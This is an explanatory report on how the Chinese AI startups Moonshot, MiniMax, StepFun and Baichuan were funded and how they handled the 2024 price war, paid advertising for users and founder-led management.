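# Work culture at Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan under funding and price pressure

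## The four companies, their founders and their money before the price war

Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan are Chinese startups that build foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models that are expensive to train and can support many different products. MiniMax started work in January 2022. The other three date from early 2023, soon after OpenAI's ChatGPT convinced investors that such models were worth funding. Journalists usually group the four with Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 01.AI as the "AI tigers", though The Information calls them the "six little dragons".

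By March 2024, investors valued Moonshot and MiniMax at about $2.5 billion each. Within a year, the four companies had faced a price war and an expensive contest for users, and DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, had released a strong model for free. It is hard to judge whether fear for survival then changed how careful, open or patient the four companies were unless we know what they spent beforehand, who funded them and what the funders expected.

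### Founders and first models

Yan Junjie, who founded MiniMax, earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2015. He spent more than six years at SenseTime, a computer vision company, and became a vice president there, according to *Directors and Senior Management*, a chapter of MiniMax's Hong Kong listing filing. In the same filing, MiniMax says it started with just over ten researchers and spent about $80,000 on research in its first month. It had a text model, abab 1, by April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November, and an experimental chat product with about 100,000 users by the end of the year. It reached a mass audience later with Talkie, an app for conversation with invented characters released in June 2023, and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye, released that September. Early backers included the venture firm IDG and the game developer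 miHoYo, and Tencent and Alibaba joined in later rounds, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot had the strongest research reputation of his generation of founders. He studied at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon, worked at Google Brain and Meta, and was first author of Transformer-XL and XLNet, two much-cited papers on language models. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* gives this background alongside a translated February 2024 interview with him. He left his existing startup, Recurrent AI, in early 2023 to found Moonshot. Caixin Global, in a summary labelled as AI-generated, reports that five Recurrent AI investors filed for arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that Yang and a co-founder began raising money for Moonshot before obtaining the waivers they needed.

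Moonshot launched its chatbot, Kimi Chat, in October 2023. The South China Morning Post reported that its context window, the amount of text the model can work on at once, was 200,000 Chinese characters. Moonshot raised this to 2 million in early 2024. Gulf News, citing people familiar with the deal, reported that Alibaba led a $1 billion round in February 2024 that raised Moonshot's valuation eight-fold to about $2.5 billion. The company was less than a year old, and the increase implies a previous valuation of roughly $300 million.

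Jiang Daxin came to StepFun from Microsoft, where he had worked on the Bing search engine and risen to global vice president. According to Huxiu's *阶跃星辰* (2026), which draws on early employees' accounts, he gave Microsoft a ten-page technical paper in early 2023 arguing that it should train its own large models. Microsoft chose to keep backing OpenAI, and Jiang left to build his own. StepFun started in April 2023. By then, Cheng writes in *As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise?*, investors' money had largely gone to earlier entrants, so the first round relied on the founders' personal contacts at HongShan, Qiming Venture Partners and IDG Capital. It still valued StepFun at $1 billion or more. A second round brought in 5Y Capital, Shunwei Capital and Lenovo's investment arm. Cheng doesn't say how much either round raised. In March 2024 Jiang publicly presented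 a language model with 100 billion parameters, a version that also handled images, a preview of a trillion-parameter model, a chat assistant and a role-playing app.

Wang Xiaochuan was already well known in China for the search engine Sogou, which he ran until Tencent took it over in 2021. He founded Baichuan in April 2023 and within months released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone could download, run and adapt. MiniMax did not release an open text model until January 2025. Baichuan announced a $300 million round in October 2023 from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. By February 2024, EqualOcean's *Moonshot AI Secures Over USD 1 Billion* counted it among the model startups whose valuations had reached $1 billion.

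### Why the spending comes first

A foundation model company pays for most of its work before it has anything to sell. Training uses thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months, to adjust the model's parameters (the internal numbers that encode what it has learned) against an enormous body of data. In the ChinaTalk translation, Yang said that training the best models of early 2024 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and he expected Moonshot to reach the upper figure within a year. Researchers had found that models improve fairly predictably as their size, data and computation grow, a pattern they call the scaling law, so a company that wanted a better model the next year had to plan to spend more. Yang thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, had cost only several tens of millions of dollars to train, but that the full ambition, AI able to do the whole range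 of human intellectual work, would cost tens of billions.

MiniMax spent $4.1 million on computing for training in 2022 and $47.2 million in 2023, according to its *Financial Information*. Research staff cost another $18.7 million in 2023, when the company's revenue was $3.5 million.

Staff were expensive because hardly anyone had experience of building such models. Yang called this shortage the real limit on hiring. Startups could not always match the cash that large companies paid, so they made up the difference with share options, the right to buy company shares at a set price. One engineer told Huxiu that he joined StepFun in 2023 for less cash than his previous job paid, with options covering the gap. Staff earned their options over two to four years, and the options were worth something only if the company lasted and its shares rose. A higher valuation therefore helped a company recruit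 as well as raise money. MiniMax's investors paid $4.22 a share in March 2022, $6.91 in May 2023 and $10.46 in March 2024, which made earlier options worth more on paper.

Then there is the cost of use. A model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a word or part of one, and every token it processes takes computing time. Companies sell this either inside their own apps or through an API, a paid connection that lets another firm's software send requests to the model. Suppose a company handles N tokens in a year, earns an average of p on each and spends c on computing for each, while training, salaries and other costs that do not depend on use come to F. Its result for the year is

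N(p − c) − F.

Enough growth will cover F if p is larger than c, but if p is smaller, each additional user adds to the loss.

In 2023, before research spending, MiniMax made money on its business services and lost money on its consumer apps. The API and other business services brought in $2.7 million and cost $0.7 million to provide. The apps brought in less than $0.8 million and cost $3.6 million, nearly five times as much, because most people used them free. About 3.1 million people opened a MiniMax app in an average month, but only about 120,000 paid anything during the year. Business services had a high margin, but the $2 million they yielded was tiny beside a research budget of $70 million. Of the factors behind that margin, price was the most exposed to competitors, as the price cuts of 2024 showed.

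In the meantime, such a company depends on its runway, the time its cash will last at the current rate of loss. MiniMax's headline loss for 2023 is a misleading guide to its runway. The company reported a loss of $269.2 million, but $176.8 million of that was a non-cash accounting charge for the increased value of its preferred shares. Its cash burn, which MiniMax defines as operating outflow plus capital spending and lease payments, was $65.9 million. At the end of 2023 it held about $314 million in cash, deposits and short-term financial assets. That would last nearly five years at the 2023 rate, but only about fourteen months at the 2024 rate of $260.7 million a year, which was higher because MiniMax trained bigger models and advertised more.

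### What investors were buying

Investors did not pay these prices for revenue. MiniMax's $1.6 billion valuation in July 2023 was more than 450 times its revenue for the full year. To list in Hong Kong, the company had to explain why its value had risen from round to round, and its explanations, given below with the sums, are almost entirely about launches.

| Last agreement signed | Raised | Valuation including the new money | MiniMax's main reason for the rise |
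|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | $31 million | $200 million | (first round) |
| March 2022 | $50 million | $550 million | The expected launch of abab 1 |
| May 2023 | $257 million | $1,157 million | First API customer; the text model abab 5.5 |
| July 2023 | $50 million | $1,600 million | Launch of Talkie |
| March 2024 | $654 million | $2,554 million | Launch of Xingye, a speech model and the text model abab 6 |

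MiniMax wrote these reasons years later for a regulator, and they are probably too neat. ChatGPT appeared between the second and third funding rounds, and the excitement about it must have contributed to the rise in value that MiniMax credits to abab 5.5. It is also hard to believe that one app added a third to the company's value in the nine weeks between May and July 2023. But the explanations fit what Yang said at the time. He told his interviewers that a vision is abstract and that a startup has to "prove our worth through delivering real models and products". His example was Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which he said had received much more funding immediately after releasing them.

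Investors were buying a chance at a very large market. With no profits to go by, they judged that chance by how well a startup's model scored, how much people talked about its app and how many users it had. A startup with a year or two of cash has to produce such results before the money runs low, preferably well before, because a founder who must raise money next month has little bargaining power. This makes it hard to finance work that takes three years and shows nothing in the first two. It also makes it hard to finance much safety testing, which succeeds when nothing goes wrong. This doesn't prove that the four companies neglected either kind of work, but the incentive to do so existed before the price war.

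Investment contracts added to the pressure, though less than one might expect. MiniMax's investors held preferred shares that gave them the right to appoint directors, to be paid first in a liquidation and, under certain conditions, to make the company buy their shares back. But from July 2023 each of the founders' main shares carried ten votes, while each investor's share carried one. Yan therefore did not have to fear being outvoted on most questions, though he still had to worry about whether investors would sign the next funding agreement.

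### Labs inside large companies

Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, were building similar models. Their researchers also had to show results, but their funding came from a parent company with other businesses. Alibaba bought back $12.5 billion of its own shares in the fiscal year to March 2024, about twelve times all the funding MiniMax had raised or signed for since its founding. A lab with such a parent can lose money on every query for years if management thinks the market is worth having. It can also send the parent's existing users to a new AI app, whereas a startup has to find its own users. The lab could still be reorganised or lose an executive's support, but its losses will not bankrupt the parent.

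The startups used the drawbacks of large companies to recruit. An engineer who joined StepFun in December 2023 told Huxiu that large companies had plenty of chips, but they were scattered across departments, and gathering a few thousand for one project could take months of coordination. StepFun had its own machine room, which it used for a single purpose. Caixin Global reported that Yang had turned down Apple because he believed large technology companies were too slow to turn research into products.

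The two groups were not fully separate, either. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* records an investment of about $0.8 billion for about 36% of Moonshot. Alibaba also led MiniMax's March 2024 funding round, and an Alibaba investment executive joined MiniMax's board that month. Alibaba rented computing to MiniMax as well. The filing's chapter on *Connected Transactions* describes a cloud services agreement between them from 2025, and MiniMax states that the business relationship predates the investment. Alibaba was therefore a shareholder, a supplier and, with its own Qwen models, a competitor. MiniMax maintains that Alibaba has no part in its daily management. Even so, a startup in this position could lose both a backer and a source of computing through a single decision by Alibaba.

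### How good the evidence is

MiniMax's stock exchange documents include its listing filing, with accountants' figures for 2022 to 2024, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), with an auditor's report. The numbers deserve a good deal of trust, but the text around them is the company's case for itself, and one passage wrongly dates miHoYo's first investment to 2011, a decade before MiniMax existed.

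Information about Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan comes mostly from interviews with founders, leaks to reporters and the memories of employees, many of them unnamed. Moonshot was still preparing to list in November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the investment research firm Sacra, and so was StepFun, according to Huxiu.

Leaked deal prices have proved fairly accurate where later documents allow a check. Fortune (2024) reported that MiniMax was valued at about $2.5 billion in March 2024, and the filing gives $2.554 billion. Alibaba's purchase implies that Moonshot was worth about $2.2 billion, less than the $2.5 billion reported in the press. Rounding explains part of the gap, and Alibaba may have bought some of its shares at a lower price. The reports are less reliable about who invested. TechNode (2024), citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, lists HongShan and Meituan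 among the investors in Moonshot's $1 billion round, while Gulf News describes them as earlier backers whom Alibaba joined.

Motives are harder to check than prices. Yang gave his interview within days of the news of that round, and his likely readers included future investors and recruits. The StepFun employees were recalling events in late 2026, when the company was in court with former staff over their options, and the dispute may have affected what they chose to remember. MiniMax's accounts can't substitute for the missing ones either. MiniMax had started a year earlier, had a different mix of products and earned part of its income from companion apps abroad, so its ratio of research spending to revenue is a poor guide to what Moonshot or Baichuan spent in the same year.

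## Price cuts and paid advertising in 2024

In 2023 MiniMax's business customers paid almost four times what it cost to serve them. In May 2024 much larger companies cut the price of comparable services by up to 97% and gave some models away. That year the startups, especially Moonshot, also bought advertisements for apps that most people used for free. The price cuts reduced what a company could earn on each token, and the advertising increased its costs even if the new users never paid anything.

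### The cuts of May 2024

The price war started on 6 May, when DeepSeek, a lab backed by the quantitative fund High-Flyer, released its V2 model. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and 2 yuan per million tokens of output (the text the model produces), according to *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*, KrASIA's translation of a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Baidu then charged 120 yuan per million output tokens for its Wenxin 4.0 model.

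Two design changes made the low price possible, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. One was a "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the model runs for each token. The other was multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record of earlier text that the model keeps in memory. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, denied that he was trying to win customers. In a July 2024 interview quoted in Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China*, he said his principle was neither to lose money nor to make excessive profits, and that the price was slightly above cost.

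The large companies followed within two weeks. All prices below are in yuan per million tokens, from KrASIA's account.

| Date (2024) | Company | Model | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | V2 | (new model) | 1 input, 2 output |
| 11 May | Zhipu | GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao | (new price list) | 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
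| 21 May | Baidu | Ernie Speed, Ernie Lite | paid | free |

Baidu responded to Alibaba's price cuts about four hours later. Tencent and the speech technology company iFlytek followed the next day. Tencent made its lightest model free and cut the price of a standard one by almost 88% for input and 50% for output, according to *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (Zheng, 2024).

Some of the announced percentages make the companies' pricing look better than it was. ByteDance advertised Doubao as 99.3% cheaper than the industry, which was a comparison with competitors rather than a cut to its own price. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) traces the figure to an Alibaba model that cost 120 yuan per million tokens. The cuts also left out much of the market. Wang Fei and Wang Yuxia (2024), analysts at the Chinese government think tank CCID, found that the free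 models were mainly lightweight ones. General-purpose models had become nearly free, but prices for the strongest and most specialised models stayed the same. Zhipu still charged 100 yuan per million tokens for GLM-4. Fees for adapting a model to a customer's data, or installing it on a customer's machines, did not change either.

### What a cut does to the margin

Alibaba's Qwen-Long shows the effect on a seller. Alibaba has not published what the model costs to run, so the cost here is an assumption, taken from what insiders said about the industry. Executives at Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and other companies told the magazine Caijing that the gross margin on running models had been above 60% before May and was negative after the cuts, a report relayed by Fu, in *Subsidies Can't Buy Loyalty*. At a price of 20 yuan, a 60% margin means a cost of 8 yuan. For each million tokens, then:

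- before the cut, 20 − 8 = 12 yuan of gross profit;
- after the cut, 0.5 − 8 = −7.5 yuan, a loss.

Each additional customer now adds to the loss. To break even at the new price, the seller would have to cut its cost per million tokens by about 94%, from 8 yuan to 0.5. To restore the 60% margin, it would have to cut the cost to 0.2 yuan. It would then earn 0.3 yuan per million tokens, down from 12, and would have to sell forty times as many tokens to make the same profit.

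Eight yuan is probably too high for Qwen-Long. The 60% was a rough figure for the whole industry, and DeepSeek was apparently covering its costs at 1 and 2 yuan. KrASIA reported a gross margin of over 70% on High-Flyer's computing cluster, which seems much higher than Liang's slight profit, but that figure assumes servers running at peak use. A startup with fewer customers has more idle machines, so each token it sells costs more to produce.

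At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, MiniMax's Yan Junjie said that the cost of running leading models had fallen roughly tenfold in a year and that he expected another such drop within one or two years (TechNode, 2025). A tenfold drop would reduce the 8 yuan in the example to 0.8, still above the new price. Prices for other services also fell. Custom projects that had sold for more than 10 million yuan in 2023 were offered for as little as 200,000 in 2025.

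Alibaba and Baidu could afford to lose money on tokens because they sold other services to the same customers. Wang and Wang note that customers of Baidu's cloud platform could call some models for free but paid for deployment, fine-tuning, evaluation and data management. KrASIA's report compares the models to a storefront for the cloud business. None of the four companies had such a cloud business, and Moonshot and MiniMax were customers of Alibaba's cloud business.

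### How the four companies answered

Kai-Fu Lee said on 21 May that his company, 01.AI, which is not one of the four in this report, would stay out of the price war and keep charging 20 yuan per million tokens for its newest model.

Moonshot did not cut its API prices, but on 1 July it opened a public test of context caching, which it said could save developers up to 90% on long texts, according to Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Kimi 'Context Caching' Feature Starts Public Beta*. Normally, a developer who asks twenty questions about one long contract pays for the model to process the contract twenty times. With caching, Moonshot stores the processed contract and charges for the storage. On 7 August it halved the storage fee from 10 yuan to 5 yuan per million tokens per minute, as reported in TMTPost's *MoonShot AI's Kimi Platform Slashes Cache Storage Costs by 50%* (2024). Storing a 100,000-token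 document for ten minutes then cost 5 yuan instead of 10. Caching was a cheaper way to compete than a general price cut, since it reduces Moonshot's computing as well as the customer's bill.

It is less certain whether the other three, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan, cut prices. Wang and Wang name Zhipu and DeepSeek as examples of startups that did, and KrASIA's survey includes no cut by any of the three. Neither list is presented as complete, so one of the three may have made a smaller cut that month.

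In public the founders sounded calm. *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* (Cheng, 2024) reports that Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan welcomed the price war at a Beijing conference in June. He argued that many Chinese companies were really users of models but had trained their own out of fear of falling behind, and that low prices would make them users again and spare society some waste. Baichuan stood to gain if other companies gave up training, so this view was convenient for him, though he may have been sincere. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot expected competition to return to profitability in the long run. He said that AI then did perhaps 1% of the work in a typical workflow, and that business customers would stop choosing on price once it did more than people did.

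They had some reason to be calm, because the price cuts did little immediate damage. The technology research firm Gartner (2024) judged in August that price falls of more than 90% would have very limited short-term effect on businesses, which were at an early stage of adoption and had few options for deploying the models. StepFun's Jiang Daxin had already decided against selling customised models to companies, and Moonshot's main product was a free app. MiniMax had slightly more to lose. Its business services brought in $2.7 million in 2023 and would have brought in less than $0.1 million at a fortieth of the price, but that loss was small compared with its research budget.

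The price cuts reduced what these companies could expect to earn later. Wang and Wang describe a trap in which a startup that matches the cuts may run out of cash, while one that doesn't may lose its customers and then its next round of funding. Because selling API access looked like a poor business, consumers mattered more to the startups' plans, and the companies had a theory of why even free users were valuable.

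### The data flywheel

Early members of StepFun's product team described the theory to Huxiu as a "data flywheel". A company builds an app on its model and uses data from users' conversations and feedback to improve the model. The better model makes a better app, which attracts more users. According to Huxiu, almost every company building large models was telling a similar story in early 2024.

It was reasonable at the time to believe that conversations with users would improve the models. Developers already trained chatbots on people's preferences between answers, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Wang and Wang cite this as a reason for cutting prices as well, since cheap access brings in new conversations. Other data looked scarce. Fu points to a study in *Nature* suggesting that models trained repeatedly on machine-written text degenerate within a few generations,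 which seemed to leave outside sources as the main supply of good data. Yang's version of the theory fitted Moonshot's scientific ambitions. In spring 2024, the trade outlet AI Technology Review reported in *The Rise of Moonshot from the Perspective of China's LLMs* that he believed early progress would come from the scaling law for models, but that the scale of user data would matter more over a longer period.

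Founders also had the example of the previous generation of Chinese internet companies. Meituan in food delivery and Didi in ride-hailing had paid enormous subsidies to win customers and had ended up dominating their markets. A founder who believed in the flywheel could expect the same dominance and a better model as well.

StepFun, though, found at least two of the theory's assumptions weak. One was that more use improves the model. StepFun's role-playing app, Maopaoya, collected plenty of entertaining chat, but the team found that these conversations did little to improve the model's general ability or its performance on complex tasks. The other was that a better model attracts more users. In November 2024 StepFun's Step-2 ranked first among Chinese models and fifth in the world on LiveBench, a public test of language models, yet the company's chat assistant, Yuewen, was not among the top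 ten general AI apps the following month.

Maopaoya was also expensive to run. Every message required computing, and more users meant more spending on checking content. The team tried different models to cut costs and for a time thought the gap between income and costs might narrow, but Maopaoya still needed many more users.

### What the companies spent on users

Buying advertisements was the quick way to get new users. Jiang said in March 2024 that StepFun was spending a few million yuan a month on each of its two apps.

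Moonshot went much further. Jiang's *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads* cites estimates by the marketing analytics firm AppGrowing that AI companies spent more than 500 million yuan ($70.2 million) on promotion in the third quarter of 2024, including 200 million by ByteDance and 150 million by Moonshot. Zhang's *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* (2025) puts Kimi's spending in October at 199 million yuan, about $28 million. That ranked Kimi sixteenth among all apps in China, with a budget about a sixth of the shopping app Pinduoduo's. Zhang puts the total for AI apps at over 300 million yuan as of 29 October. If that total covers only October, as it seems to, Kimi may have accounted for more than half of it.

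Much of the money went to the video site Bilibili, which is popular with students and young professionals. A Bilibili creator who often takes paid work told Fu's publication that no other client except Pinduoduo had seemed so rich.

MiniMax also advertised more in 2024. Its cash burn rose by almost $195 million that year, but the increase includes spending on both training and marketing, and MiniMax promoted Talkie abroad as well as Xingye in China. The increase therefore doesn't show how much MiniMax spent to attract Chinese users.

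Yang guessed that training GPT-4 had cost several tens of millions of dollars. If he was right, one to three months of advertising at Moonshot's October rate would have paid for a training run of the same size. Moonshot also could not spend all its money freely. An investor told the reporter Zhou Wenmeng that $600 million of Alibaba's $790 million had to sit in a jointly managed account for buying Alibaba's cloud services, while AI Technology Review put the restricted share at over 40%. If the investor's figure is right, little more than $400 million of the February 2024 round was free for everything else, and advertising at the October rate would have used it up in about fifteen months.

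### Two estimates that do not match

A widely repeated estimate puts the cost per Kimi user at 12 to 13 yuan and the total daily cost at 200,000 yuan. Compared with this estimate, the October figure looks implausible at first.

The estimate comes from an article that Zhou wrote for Sina Technology in about late March 2024. Its source was one investor, quoted under the pseudonym Li Liang, who had backed a Chinese model startup that Zhou does not name. Li put advertising at about 10 yuan per user and the computing for each new user's questions at another 2 or 3. Zhou then multiplied the total by Kimi's estimated downloads from app stores, which averaged 17,805 a day over the previous month:

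- 17,805 × 12 = 213,660 yuan a day;
- 17,805 × 13 = 231,465 yuan a day.

The 200,000 is therefore a sum of money, not a number of users. (An English version of the article gives the result in hundreds of millions, which is inconsistent with the multiplication, and Fu dates the estimate to early 2023, before Kimi existed.) Li and Zhou's numbers imply a cost of between 6.4 and 6.9 million yuan over thirty days in the spring. Kimi's reported spending in October averaged 6.4 million yuan a day, about as much as for that whole month.

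Even misreading the 200,000 as new users would not explain the difference. At 12 to 13 yuan each, 200,000 new users a day would cost 2.4 to 2.6 million yuan daily, or 74 to 81 million over October, well under half of 199 million.

Most of the difference is probably real growth. The two figures are seven months apart, and AppGrowing's estimate for the third quarter, about 50 million yuan a month, falls between them. Users had also become more expensive to acquire. Fu writes that by the autumn, media reports put the cost of a registered Kimi user on Bilibili at 30 yuan or more. At 30 yuan each, 199 million yuan buys about 6.6 million users, or 214,000 a day. That is plausible if many of them soon left, since Kimi's monthly users rose by an average of about 3.5 million a month between June and November. At the spring price of 10 yuan, the same budget would have bought almost 20 million users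 in a month, which is hard to believe because Kimi had only about 22 million monthly users in November.

The methods differ as well. Zhou left out people who came through Kimi's website or through mini-programs inside other apps, and counted every download as if Moonshot had paid for it, including those by people who had simply heard of Kimi. Zhang does not name the firm behind the October figure. If that firm used a method like AppGrowing's, it inferred spending from public accounts, user numbers and typical advertising rates, which would overstate spending by a large customer with a discount. AppGrowing offers its figures "for reference" only. It is safer to conclude that Moonshot's monthly advertising spending rose steeply during 2024, to tens of millions of yuan and perhaps to 200 million, than to rely on either exact number.

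### Who had users at the end of the year

Moonshot's spending brought in users. The table combines the data firm QuestMobile's counts of monthly active users in 2024, in millions, as reported by Peng in *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November* and by Huxiu.

| App | Company | June | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 27.5 | 56 | 75.2 |
| Kimi | Moonshot | 4.6 | 22 | 21.0 |
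| Ernie Bot | Baidu | about 10 | about 10 | 12.2 |
| Xingye (companion app) | MiniMax | | | 6.6 |
| Maoxiang (companion app) | ByteDance | | | 5.4 |

StepFun's Yuewen and Maopaoya were outside the leading group in their categories. *Kimi Garners 36 Million MAUs* (Sun, 2024) reported that Moonshot claimed more than 36 million monthly users for October, which was higher than QuestMobile's count. QuestMobile counted only the app, whereas Moonshot probably also included people who used Kimi through a browser or a mini-program.

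Kimi's user count nearly quintupled in five months and then stopped growing, while Doubao added 19 million users in December alone. Kimi's weak point was retention. Fu cites third-party data for July that show 24.05 million visits to Kimi by 3.99 million visitors, or about six visits each over the month. An average can hide a loyal minority among many one-time visitors, but this one doesn't suggest a daily habit. In November Yang called retention "crucial and directly tied to progress in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities). By September 2025, some seven months after Moonshot suspended its advertising, Kimi had 9.67 million monthly users, according to the machine-generated summary of Caixin's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). Many of the users gained through advertising had evidently left, though by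 then they could also switch to DeepSeek's free app.

Xingye, MiniMax's companion app, was a partial exception. It had slightly more users than ByteDance's rival app, and iDigital's *2024年移动端AI应用场景研究报告* (2025), a market report on mobile AI, found that Xingye's audience had doubled over the year and spent an average of 66.5 minutes a month in the app. That is not much time, but MiniMax had kept up with ByteDance in this niche, which neither Kimi nor Yuewen managed in general chat.

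### Competing with companies that owned the audience

By AppGrowing's estimate, ByteDance spent only a third more on advertising than Moonshot in the third quarter, and Moonshot may well have spent more on Kimi than ByteDance did on Doubao in October. ByteDance had a bigger advantage in Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which had more than 700 million monthly users. Baidu's search engine had 600 million. Chen Yan, research director at QuestMobile, told Peng that these people were more likely to use Doubao and Baidu's Ernie Bot than other AI apps. ByteDance can promote Doubao inside Douyin without paying anyone, though it gives up the fee another advertiser might have paid, while Moonshot had to pay for every placement.

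Industry insiders told Fu's publication that for a time ByteDance's Douyin all but banned advertisements for other companies' AI apps. ByteDance then bought the search keyword "Kimi" on Bilibili so that people looking for Moonshot's app would see Doubao. This kind of competition raises the cost of acquiring users for every company, and it hurts companies most when they have no audience of their own and no other business to fund the advertising.

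A better product gave Moonshot only a short lead. In March 2024 it announced that Kimi could handle 2 million characters, and within days Alibaba and the security company 360 announced limits of 10 million and 5 million. When Zhou's colleagues tried the public versions on a science fiction novel, Kimi read 52% of it and both rivals read all of it. Li Liang concluded that Moonshot couldn't charge for long-text reading as long as the big companies gave it away. He thought Moonshot might end up as part of Alibaba.

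Moonshot had hardly begun to charge users. They could tip Kimi between 5.2 and 399 yuan for priority at busy times. Advertising cost Moonshot 30 yuan per registered user, so it would have needed about six of the smallest tips from each one to recover that spending.

### The case for the spending

Several Moonshot investors told AI Technology Review in spring 2024 that they were not asking for commercial results yet. They wanted the company to perfect its technology first, since they hoped to own a stake in one of the strongest AI companies in the world. "In fact, capital is not as urgent as everyone imagines," one said. Yang likewise thought the point of AI was to change the world over ten or twenty years, not to find a paying market in one or two. These investors already owned shares and so had good reason to sound patient, but Li Liang, the harshest critic, had also invested in a model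 startup, quite possibly a competitor.

Advertising could also help a company raise money. Fu describes a loop in which funding paid for advertising, and the resulting user growth supported the next round. Moonshot's valuation rose from $2.5 billion in February 2024 to about $3.3 billion in the summer. If new shares sold at a higher price because Kimi had more users, the advertising could pay for itself even if nobody subscribed, at least while investors kept valuing the company by its user numbers. Chen added that, over a decade of phone apps, people had tended to settle on the leading ones. If a company waited to advertise until users were profitable, people might already have chosen Doubao.

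Falling computing costs strengthened the case for taking on users at a loss. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper in a year, as Yan later said it had, a company may lose little next year on a user who loses it money today. But the company benefits only if the user stays, and Kimi had a poor record of keeping users. Cheaper computing also did not reduce advertising spending, which was rising.

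Some in the industry told Jiang that putting products ahead of fundamental research could widen the gap with the United States. Moonshot's behaviour in 2024 only partly fits that concern. In November, soon after its most expensive known month of advertising, it presented k0-math, a mathematical reasoning model built to compete with OpenAI's o1 series. Moonshot had also stopped updating two overseas apps, Ohai and Noisee, in September, and Yang said the past year had taught the company to do a few important things well and keep its team small, as reported in Pandaily's *Moonshot AI's Yang Zhilin Claims to Have Taken the Initiative*. He was concentrating the company's spending, including advertising, on Kimi and Moonshot's models.

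StepFun, which had made a smaller bet on advertising, was the first to give it up. In December 2024 it ended large-scale advertising for Maopaoya and merged the app's team into Yuewen's. It closed Maopaoya the following year. StepFun still had money when it stopped advertising, having raised several hundred million dollars from Tencent and other investors that same month, and DeepSeek did not release its R1 model until a month later. Moonshot kept advertising until February 2025.

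## How the founders ran their companies

StepFun gave up large-scale advertising in December 2024, but Moonshot was still planning marketing campaigns. On 24 December, about 20 young Moonshot employees presented their plans to the co-founders in a weekly meeting that ended around 4 a.m. Everyone discussed every item, and the co-founders made the final decisions. One employee, two years out of university, cried in front of more than 30 colleagues after revising her Lunar New Year plan six times without satisfying the co-founders.

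The scene comes from Liu Mo (2026), an independent writer who spent 100 hours inside Moonshot for the Chinese magazine *Renwu*. According to Liu, Moonshot's advertising budget was then tens of millions of yuan a month, which suggests that the 199 million reported for October was either a peak or too high. None of the four companies had a parent company that could overrule its founders, so much depended on whom the founders listened to and how quickly they changed their minds.

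### Moonshot's five co-founders

When Liu's article appeared on 31 March 2026, Moonshot had just over 300 employees, with an average age under 30. It had no formal departments, job titles or performance targets. People worked in loose teams for algorithms, product and engineering, growth, strategy and operations. Liu lists no separate team for safety testing, though the algorithm staff may have done that work.

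Each of Moonshot's five co-founders dealt directly with 40 to 50 people, or at most 250 in total. In June 2026 the company's head of human resources told Science and Technology Daily that it had about 300 people in research and engineering, more than half of them born in the 1990s. Either some staff worked through someone else or the numbers are rough.

Employees asked other teams for help directly, without going through a manager. More than half of the about thirty people Liu interviewed had changed responsibilities several times. One had bought advertisements until DeepSeek's success in early 2025 convinced her to do something else. She studied for hundreds of hours, and Moonshot let her move to product and engineering without much hesitation.

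Yang Zhilin set Moonshot's technical direction. According to Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese publication that interviewed him in February 2024, he believed the head of an AI company must make technical judgments and carry them out decisively. His main bet then was long context, because he thought models would become a new kind of computer, and computers had always needed more memory. By January 2025 his emphasis had shifted to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that earn a reward. He opened a conversation with an experienced manager he hoped to recruit by saying "Reinforcement learning is the future". The manager had led nearly 1,000 people elsewhere, but co-founder Zhang Yutong had told him he would probably manage about two at Moonshot.

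Moonshot was willing to set aside its engineers' own designs when experiments didn't support them. Before training K2, the large model it released in 2025, the company ran many scaling experiments, smaller training runs that help predict how a design will perform at full size. None of the architectures its engineers proposed clearly beat that of DeepSeek's V3, so they used DeepSeek's. One engineer, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Kimi K2 The Open Source Way*, gave a second reason. K2 was already much larger than earlier models and used a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), and the team didn't want to add another unproven change just to be original. Engineers tend to be fond of their own designs, so the decision is fairly good evidence that test results mattered.

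Teams could make some technical decisions without waiting for a founder. During one training run, important parameters stored in a 16-bit number format began to behave dangerously. The team switched to a more precise 32-bit format halfway through, which Liu calls a snap decision.

Commercial projects were harder to settle this way. Liu describes an employee who spent a long time trying to build an overseas business without a breakthrough. Colleagues from other teams told her directly to give it up. She thought about leaving, but stayed after talking to Zhang Yutong. Anyone at Moonshot could criticise a project, but criticism from colleagues did not end it. Employees could also challenge the founders at the annual company meeting. In March 2025, recruiters asked what to say to candidates who also had an offer from DeepSeek.

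Liu thinks the company handled the hardest part of management through hiring. More than 100 recruits in the previous year had come through friends or friends of friends, and staff said they looked above all for "taste". People with similar instincts need less supervision, but they may also miss the same mistakes, however frank they are with each other.

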